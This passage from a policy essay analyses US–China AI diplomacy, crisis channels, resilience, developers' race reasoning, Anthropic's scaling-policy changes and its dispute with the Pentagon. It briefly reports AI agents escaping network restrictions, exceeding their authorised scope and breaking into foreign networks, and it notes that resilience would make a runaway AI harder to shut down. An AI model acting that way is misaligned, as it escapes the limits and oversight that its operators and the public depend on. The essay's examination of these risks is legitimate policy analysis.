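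Triolo added that both governments would first need to make their own companies report serious incidents, because they cannot pass on what they do not know. California law gives frontier developers 15 days to report most critical safety incidents to a state agency. That may be soon enough for a regulator, but it would be too late for a foreign government that had only hours to decide whether it was under attack.

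### What Shenzhen produced in November

On 10 November Bessent said he expected the dialogue to include an exchange of methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen nine days later. It is unclear whether officials also held a separate session of the dialogue that month. The Korea Times had suggested that the promised exchange might mean only the leaders' meeting.

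Written accounts of the Shenzhen talks support much less than the leaders and their officials later said aloud.

| Reported result | Who reported it | In what form |
|---|---|---|
| The two countries should coordinate against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control | China, as Xi's words to Trump | Written |
| They will draw up an action plan for a relationship of "strategic stability" | China | Written |
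| A nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought | Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin | Joint declaration |
| Humans must take part in military decisions that use AI | Bessent | Television interview |
| The two countries will set up "joint guardrails" on AI | Trump | Remarks to reporters |

Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) mentions the action plan, and Global Times quotes Xi's remarks on AI. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* notes that the leaders promised more cooperation on AI but announced no major breakthrough. News' *Trump, Xi agreed humans must stay in charge of AI military decisions* (2026) reports both the nuclear declaration and Bessent's remarks, though only the declaration was a joint text. VOA confirmed that no written statement after the talks included the agreement on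 military AI. Trump gave no details of the guardrails and did not say when negotiations might begin.

Bessent's claim may be accurate, because leaders often agree on things that their officials leave out of public statements. If so, the agreement is broader than the one Xi reached with President Biden in 2024, which covered only decisions to use nuclear weapons. But the White House included the 2024 agreement in its written account, so officials could later point to its exact words. Bessent describes the new rule in two ways in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The first version requires human involvement in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and the second only in the launch of a "major military operation". The second might allow a person to launch a thousand drones that then choose their own targets.

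The rule would also be hard to check. Nobody outside an army can see whether an officer considered a machine's recommendation or approved it within two seconds. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that the Chinese army wants AI to speed up its decisions, and that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on machine recommendations unless there are clear limits. Because armies already have a reason to break the promise and neither side can verify it, it is weak evidence of what either will do in a war.

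### Judging the talks as confidence-building

Lonergan proposes judging the September arrangement as a set of *confidence-building measures*, which are voluntary, non-binding steps that make rivals more transparent to each other and help them communicate. The test is whether such steps could reduce tensions and the risk that an accident leads to fighting. She thinks it is a mistake to judge the arrangement as arms control. It does not slow AI development or change the balance of power, and it has no means of enforcement or verification.

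By that test, the incident channel is potentially useful but unproven. It could help a government tell an AI accident from an attack, and it requires neither country to give up its lead. But a channel does little until both sides know when to use it. After their hotline opened, the American and Soviet governments took eight years to agree on when to use it for nuclear accidents.

A message through the channel would also have to be believable, because a government that had attacked deliberately might blame a runaway AI. Suppose that half of all damaging break-ins are accidents, and that governments admit 90 per cent of their accidents but pass off 30 per cent of their attacks as accidents. A victim who receives such a message should put the chance of an accident at 75 per cent. If the message had to include technical logs that attackers could fake in only 5 per cent of cases, that chance would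 rise to 95 per cent. The logs would make the message harder to fake, but they might also reveal how a company's most advanced agents work. Triolo therefore thinks the channel's survival will depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information.

Crisis channels also work only if both sides answer. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed its territory, the American defence secretary asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart, and Beijing refused the call. Chinese officials have tended to think communication should be withheld when relations are bad, which is when Americans consider it most necessary. Using the channels regularly might help. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations told VOA that the September results may be close to the most the relationship can bear, but Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University thought the two governments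 could realistically start by explaining to each other how they see AI's risks.

The American government has meanwhile tightened its chip controls. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reports that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the November rules restricting Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips. Bessent heads the Treasury and is also the lead American official for relations with China. He sees no contradiction between competing on chips and agreeing on human control, but Chinese officials may find it harder to accept reassurance about AI from the department that is trying to limit China's access to it.

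### Resilience without an agreement

A state can also prepare in case talks fail. Frelinger and Mueller call their version "AGI Rideout". They draw on the Cold War, when a secure second strike let each superpower ride out a nuclear attack and still respond. Each could build the protected silos and submarines this required without the other's permission. Frelinger and Mueller want the United States to make its AI industry harder to disrupt and to develop ways of countering a rival's AI-enabled weapons as those weapons change. Their strategy aims neither to win the race to AGI nor to slow it down.

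Similarly, shortly before Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022, Ukraine changed its law so that government data could move to computers abroad, and began copying important records there. An early Russian missile strike hit a government data centre, but the state kept working. For an AI developer, the equivalent might be the backup sites and spare electrical equipment that Mueller recommends.

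These preparations can make an attack pointless. An attack can overturn a lead only if it delays the leader by more than the length of the lead. Suppose that American developers are seven months ahead of Chinese developers. An attack on their main sites that delayed them by 18 months would put them 11 months behind. If spare sites and equipment cut the delay to three months, they would still be four months ahead, and China would have risked a war to narrow the gap by three months.

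Resilience also reduces how much rivals must trust each other for the other measures to work. Mazarr would drop MAIM's threat of sabotage and combine resilience with mutual restraint and assurance. Restraint gives the rival less to fear, assurance gives it reasons to believe that the restraint is real, and resilience limits the damage if either side has misjudged the other. A state could begin all three alone and extend them if its rival reciprocated. Software repairs and backup power supplies would be useful even if Beijing did not reciprocate.

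The main objection to this approach is that it doesn't stop the race. In the earlier example of two states choosing whether to race, suppose that resilience cuts the loss from coming second from 10 to 4. A state whose rival is racing would then stay out if it valued the loss from ruin at at least 60, rather than at least 90, because coming second would be more bearable. But if the rival held back, racing would be just as tempting as before, because resilience doesn't reduce the reward for winning.

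Frelinger and Mueller could reply that no government has found a way to stop the race, and that a government which feels safer has less reason to cut corners. That is persuasive about the danger of war but less so about loss of control, because power supplies and data centres that can survive a foreign attack would also make a runaway AI harder to shut down. Keeping copies of a model at five sites instead of one also gives thieves more places to steal it from.

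Resilience can also alarm a rival. In the 1970s, some American analysts took Soviet shelters and evacuation plans as evidence that Moscow thought it could fight and win a nuclear war. The programme was less effective than they feared, and Soviet officials could call it defensive. Chinese analysts could draw a similar conclusion if the United States moved its data centres underground and built defences against every AI-enabled weapon that China might use in retaliation. Measures that protect hospitals, banks and civilian power grids are less likely to cause such fears than measures that would mainly help a country survive a war it had started.

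## How developers should reason

Most measures that would make American AI harder to attack, or easier for a rival to trust, require private companies to cooperate. The American government did not have this problem with nuclear weapons. DuPont, a chemical company, built and ran the reactors that made plutonium for the Nagasaki bomb, but the government owned the site and the plutonium, set the schedule, and paid DuPont its costs plus a fee of one dollar. DuPont could not sell plutonium abroad or rush to beat a competitor to market.

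A frontier AI developer decides when to train a system, owns the result, sells access to it in much of the world, and loses customers if a competitor releases something better. Yet it would bear only a small part of the losses from a war. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an early release earns a developer $5 billion but raises the chance of a war costing $10 trillion by 0.1 percentage points. The expected loss is $10 billion, twice the gain, and nearly all of it falls on other people. Even an executive who takes those people into account cannot see most of the secret intelligence about the rival state and has no say over armies or diplomacy.

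### "If we stop, a worse actor wins"

Developers who think AI is dangerous and build it anyway usually give the same reason. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) warns that if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The argument has four premises:

1. If we stop, our rival will continue.
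2. The rival will then close the gap and overtake us.
3. The rival would do worse with the most advanced AI than we would.
4. Our staying in front makes a good outcome more likely.

"We" can mean a company or a country, and the premises are not equally strong in the two cases.

If one American developer stopped alone, the others would almost certainly continue. That is no argument against regulation, because they all answer to the same government, which could slow them together by law. Opponents of regulation point to China. David Sacks, an investor who has advised Trump on AI, wrote that an agency testing models before release would "handicap the U.S. relative to China, which will not adopt the same constraints", according to Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026). China might well refuse to copy American safety rules, but its companies also wait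 for approval. Since 2023, it has required developers to submit public chatbots for assessment and registration, mainly to control political content.

The second premise is strong between American companies. A developer that stops loses the revenue it needs to buy chips and pay researchers, so a competitor with similar hardware could soon pass it. It is less clear whether Chinese developers could do the same. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that they keep up partly by *drafting*, as a cyclist does behind the leader. They train on American models' answers (distillation), adopt methods that Americans have already proved, and buy training data months later at a fraction of the price. The article cites an estimate that the American advantage in computing power should produce a lead of about 13 months, and that distillation lets Chinese developers close about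 half of that gap.

A rival that makes some of its progress by following the leader slows down when the leader does. Suppose that both countries now make one month of progress each month, and that half of China's progress comes from following the Americans. If American developers cut their pace in half, China's would fall by a quarter. A nine-month American lead would then last 36 months, compared with 18 if China made all its progress independently. ChinaTalk concludes that limits on computing power or automated research would use up some of the American lead but probably not all of it. Holding finished models back for longer might not shrink the lead, because Chinese developers would have to wait for them too, but it would not slow companies' private development.

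Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, gives more weight to the US advantage in chips than to how many months ahead its models are. He estimates that the United States has about nine times China's AI computing power, and that a leading American developer has about 3.5 times as much as its Chinese counterpart. If their models were equally good, that might let the American developer do research 1.9 times as fast, so it could give up some of its lead and regain it later. The estimate is rough, and he considers several ways the advantage could fail, such as China pooling its chips in one project while American companies keep theirs separate, or export controls no longer working.

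The third premise is hard to establish between American companies, since each tends to consider itself the careful one. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), the head of Anthropic concedes that his own company has had incidents like the one at Hugging Face, though less severe. In a passage quoted in *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026), he argues that a Chinese lead would be worse because Chinese projects would run safety risks that American companies are "carefully preventing" and, even if they avoided disaster, could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones.

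This year's incidents weaken the first reason. The second is more persuasive, because the Chinese government answers to no independent courts or free elections and would face fewer obstacles to using AI against its own citizens or other countries. But, as Fearon argued about drone swarms, a better model does not produce weapons by itself. Bauschard makes the same point and accuses Amodei of contradicting himself by fearing that AI will escape human control while assuming that it would obey Beijing. This is unfair, because Amodei's two reasons cover separate cases, one in which a Chinese AI escapes control and one in which it obeys a government that misuses it.

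Even if a rival would do worse, the fourth premise can fail, because staying in the race may hurry everyone else and give them models to copy. Let w be a developer's chance of winning if it stays, a the chance that its AI would be safe, b the same chance for whoever would win in its place, and h the amount by which its presence lowers the safety of every competitor, itself included. Staying makes a safe outcome more likely only if

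**w × (a − b) > h**

If a developer has a 30 per cent chance of winning, and its AI would be safe with probability 0.9 compared with 0.8 for a rival's, its participation raises the chance that the winning AI is safe by three percentage points. If its presence also makes the race more dangerous by more than three points, it would do better to leave. Nobody can measure how much danger its presence adds, and the developer is likely to overestimate how much safer its AI would be than a rival's.

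People often weaken the argument further by switching from talking about the company to talking about the country. In a paper about 2028, Anthropic writes that democracies "must lead in AI development and deployment". But if Anthropic closed tomorrow, the company in front would probably be OpenAI or Google, not DeepSeek. Fear of China is a reason for the United States to keep a strong AI industry, but it is a much weaker reason for any single American company to continue, and no reason for one to oppose rules that would slow all American companies by less than their lead over China.

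### What developers have promised

Anthropic has changed its commitments in line with this argument. In its 2024 policy, it committed not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, whatever its competitors did. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, separates what the company will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and makes any delay depend on competitors.

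| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model, and clear evidence shows that no competitor soon will | To delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, but only while it believes it has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument | To match or exceed their precautions, and delay until it can |
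| A competitor has a much better safeguard that would be no more costly for Anthropic | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

The table has no row for a close race against careless competitors, the situation the "worse actor" argument describes. Anthropic makes no promise to delay in that case. It also gives no figure for a "significant lead", and admits that it often won't know which situation it is in. Competitors can keep their best models private, so a developer that wanted to continue could usually find some reason to think they were close behind.

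There is a case for the change. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an outside analysis, reports that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had reached a dangerous threshold, because admitting it would trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. A company could also always rewrite a voluntary promise. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, written by an Anthropic employee in a personal capacity, notes that earlier versions of the policy specifically warned that the company might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (July 2026) keeps the same reasoning but redefines a highly capable model as one that could replace all of the company's research staff at a competitive cost, or that has probably helped double the pace of AI progress.

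In June 2026, Anthropic said that a pause by one laboratory would only change who leads. Quartz (2026) reported Anthropic's view that a credible slowdown would need several leading laboratories in different countries to stop on the same terms and check one another. "Pacing the Frontier", a July letter from more than 1,300 computer scientists employed at frontier AI companies, dealt specifically with automated AI research. The think tank IFP has since recommended using the American dialogue with China to draft joint guidelines and prepare ways to verify them.

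Amodei's September essay went further than the June statement because it included a step Anthropic would take alone. Outside evaluators would work inside the company, as supervisors sometimes do at banks, with access like an employee's, and would report on whether it kept its safety commitments. Next, he wants developers in democracies to agree on common standards and limits on the pace of progress, with government help where the law makes coordination difficult. He hopes democratic and authoritarian governments will eventually coordinate too. He says an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger, now that researchers have models capable enough to be worth studying.

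Sam Altman agreed and said that pacing had been a main topic at OpenAI in recent weeks, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. He also promised to let evaluators in. Mark Zuckerberg did not join them. He implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and cited Meta's decision to delay one of its own models over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat. In an August essay quoted by Rendall and colleagues, he had called for "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals".

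OpenAI's pauses are better evidence of what a developer will do than any of these statements, because the company gave up time and sales to make them. In August 2026 it announced that it had suspended part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. In September it paused more work after an agent got past its network restrictions, and it shelved the October release of a new model that, as Reuters reported, did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. OpenAI did not wait for a competitor to promise the same, but it stopped after specific failures and for limited periods, which is easier than slowing down over a danger that nobody has yet seen. Parrack suggests that a developer might lose little by keeping a steadier pace, since OpenAI had already lost weeks to months to failed training runs and forced pauses.

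Chinese developers have made promises too. In May 2024 Zhipu joined the main American developers in signing the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. The signatories pledged not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below thresholds they had set, and they did not make this conditional on what competitors did. That December, 17 Chinese companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, signed domestic commitments on testing, security and transparency. Nobody enforces either document, and a signatory can add conditions later, as Anthropic did. But the documents are evidence against the claim that Chinese companies reject restraint on principle. In an analysis of Anthropic's June proposal, Fudan University concluded that the proposal would remain viable only if both countries took part.

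### Security, location and publication

A developer can secure its models without deciding whether it should race. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it leads by nine months and has a 40 per cent chance of losing the whole lead to theft, so its expected lead is 5.4 months. Spending two months on security would shorten the lead to seven months, but if that cut the chance of theft to 10 per cent, the expected lead would rise to 6.3 months. Safety researchers would also have more time. A developer that fears a worse actor has the most reason to accept this delay, since a thief may also strip the safeguards from a stolen model.

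Companies probably cannot keep out a determined state alone. RAND ranks the security of AI models on five levels, and Anthropic recommends roughly the fourth for AI that can automate research, but does not promise to reach it. The possibility of war should also change which thieves a developer prepares for. In May 2025, Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders and employees working for a foreign state from the threats that its main security standard had to stop, arguing that the models of the time did not justify the expense. In a crisis, recruiting or threatening an employee might be a rival state's quickest way to steal a model.

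The location of data centres has mattered more since Iran struck Amazon's in the Gulf. Under the laws of war, an attacker may hit a civilian building only if its use contributes effectively to military action and destroying it would bring a definite military advantage. A data centre that hosts both military planning software and hospital records could meet that test, although the attacker would still have to weigh the harm to civilians. Developers can reduce the risk to ordinary customers by running military work at separate sites. They can also avoid building essential capacity within range of a likely conflict, even where land and power are cheap. Separation gives only partial protection, because an enemy might ignore the law or misjudge a building's purpose.

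When deciding what to publish, a developer should consider what a rival would do with the information. A more efficient training method helps the rival catch up, whereas a way to stop agents from escaping makes the rival's models less dangerous to everyone. American officials reasoned this way about nuclear weapons. In December 1962, John McNaughton, a Pentagon official, described new electronic locks for warheads in a public speech, partly so that the Soviet Union would copy them. The distinction is less clear in AI, because a company that can control its agents better can also give them harder work. A developer could still publish most safety findings and incident reports promptly, while delaying details that mainly make models stronger. It should be equally careful when advertising what its next model will do, because a frightened government may believe the claims.

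### Military work and its terms

The Pentagon has awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Anthropic's contract led to the first major legal fight over who decides how a military may use frontier AI. The company would not let the Pentagon use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous lethal weapons, according to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* (2026). The Pentagon insisted that it be free to use anything it bought for any lawful purpose. On 27 February 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth labelled the company a "supply chain risk", a term historically reserved for foreign adversaries. Hegseth also required military contractors to cut their commercial ties with Anthropic.

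Two courts have since reached different results under different laws. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco called the designation "illegal and baseless". She found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it in public, and that the Pentagon had based its risk assessment on a misunderstanding of how the company's technology worked. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that on 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld a parallel designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted that Anthropic might have "noble intentions", but thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that the company would alter Claude to prevent work the contract allowed. Anthropic said it was considering further review.

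The legal dispute reflects a difference between AI and older weapons. A company that sells a missile cannot decide later which targets it will hit, but a developer can train refusals into a model and change them with each update. An officer planning an operation needs to know that the model will work the same way next week. Anthropic makes an equally practical argument that current models are not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and a developer usually knows more than its customer about how its models fail.

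Anthropic refused only some military work. By June 2026, during the lawsuits, it had reportedly placed about six engineers with the National Security Agency to help with offensive cyber operations, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*. Chinese planners are likely to notice the engineers as well as the refusals. A developer that wants to be a restraining influence has to consider how those planners see its military work, which may matter more to them than anything in the model's published rules.

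Clearer contracts would prevent some of these fights. A developer could list the uses it excludes before the military depends on the model, give notice of any update that changes what the model will refuse, and promise to keep the service running for a fixed period if the parties fall out. The military could agree to joint tests before it widens a model's role. Negotiating these terms would make the two sides discuss whether autonomous weapons are acceptable before a war starts, though it would not settle the question.

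### What to settle before a crisis

The American government already has considerable power over companies in an emergency, though nobody knows exactly how far it extends to AI. The Defense Production Act of 1950, which Congress has to renew periodically, lets the president make companies accept government orders and fill them first. A court might have to decide whether that includes an order to retrain a model without its safeguards. A 1934 communications law lets the president take over or close certain communications facilities during a war or the threat of one, and lawyers disagree about whether it covers the internet. The Supreme Court has set limits on presidential power in emergencies, ruling in 1952 that President Truman could not seize steel mills during the Korean War without authority from Congress.

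Chinese companies have less room than American ones to resist their government. A 2010 law lets the state requisition civilian resources for national defence, and a 2017 law requires organisations to support intelligence work. American officials cite the 2017 law as a reason to treat any Chinese company as a potential arm of the state. Chinese officials can point to the US Defense Production Act in reply, but Anthropic sued the US government and won in one court, which would be very hard to imagine in China.

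The US government can also act with little warning in peacetime. The Council on Foreign Relations reports that late on a Friday in June 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest frontier models, citing unspecified national security concerns. Read literally, such an order could lock out a developer's own foreign researchers as well as allied hospitals and ministries. It might do more harm during a Taiwan crisis, because Beijing could interpret the sudden cutoff as preparation for war.

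Developers and officials could agree in advance on who may order a training run to stop, which foreign customers would keep their service, and how a company should report within hours that its AI agents have broken into a foreign network. Each developer would need some staff with security clearances who could receive a warning and act on it. However, closer ties would strengthen the belief abroad that American companies are instruments of the state. Publishing the general terms of these agreements could alarm Beijing less than leaving it to guess them.

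### By what right?

Developers' executives hold no public office, and voters cannot remove them. According to Outlook Business' *Anthropic Wins Court Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting Over AI Safety*, the Pentagon's position is that private companies should not be able to restrict military operations. Executives also have money at stake. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei published his essay, and Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that some readers took the essay for marketing.

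The usual reply is that developers make judgements about war whether or not anyone has authorised them to. In September 2022 Ukraine asked Elon Musk's SpaceX to extend its Starlink satellite internet service to the waters off Crimea so that sea drones could attack the Russian fleet. Musk refused, saying he did not want SpaceX to be complicit in a major act of war. Agreeing would also have been a judgement about the war. No American official had decided the question in advance, and the Pentagon did not sign a contract for Starlink service in Ukraine until the following year. An AI developer faces similar choices whenever it decides whom to serve, where to build and when to release a model.

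Developers cannot avoid these decisions, but it doesn't follow that they should have the last word. Where a legitimate authority can decide, a company should give it the facts and argue its case openly, as the employees who signed the July letter did when they asked the government to prepare for a slowdown. Where no authority has decided, a company can prefer reversible steps. If it delays a release, it can still publish the model next month, but it can't take back a model it has published for anyone to download.

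Refusing work is also easier to justify than imposing a policy on others, as long as the government can find another supplier. In 2018 Google let a Pentagon contract for analysing drone footage lapse after thousands of its employees protested. The military continued the project with other companies, so Google had decided only what its own staff would build. If one developer were so far ahead that nobody could replace it, its refusal would amount to a veto over national defence, and the Pentagon's objection would be much stronger. Developers want a lead so that they can be careful, but that lead would weaken their claim to decide alone.
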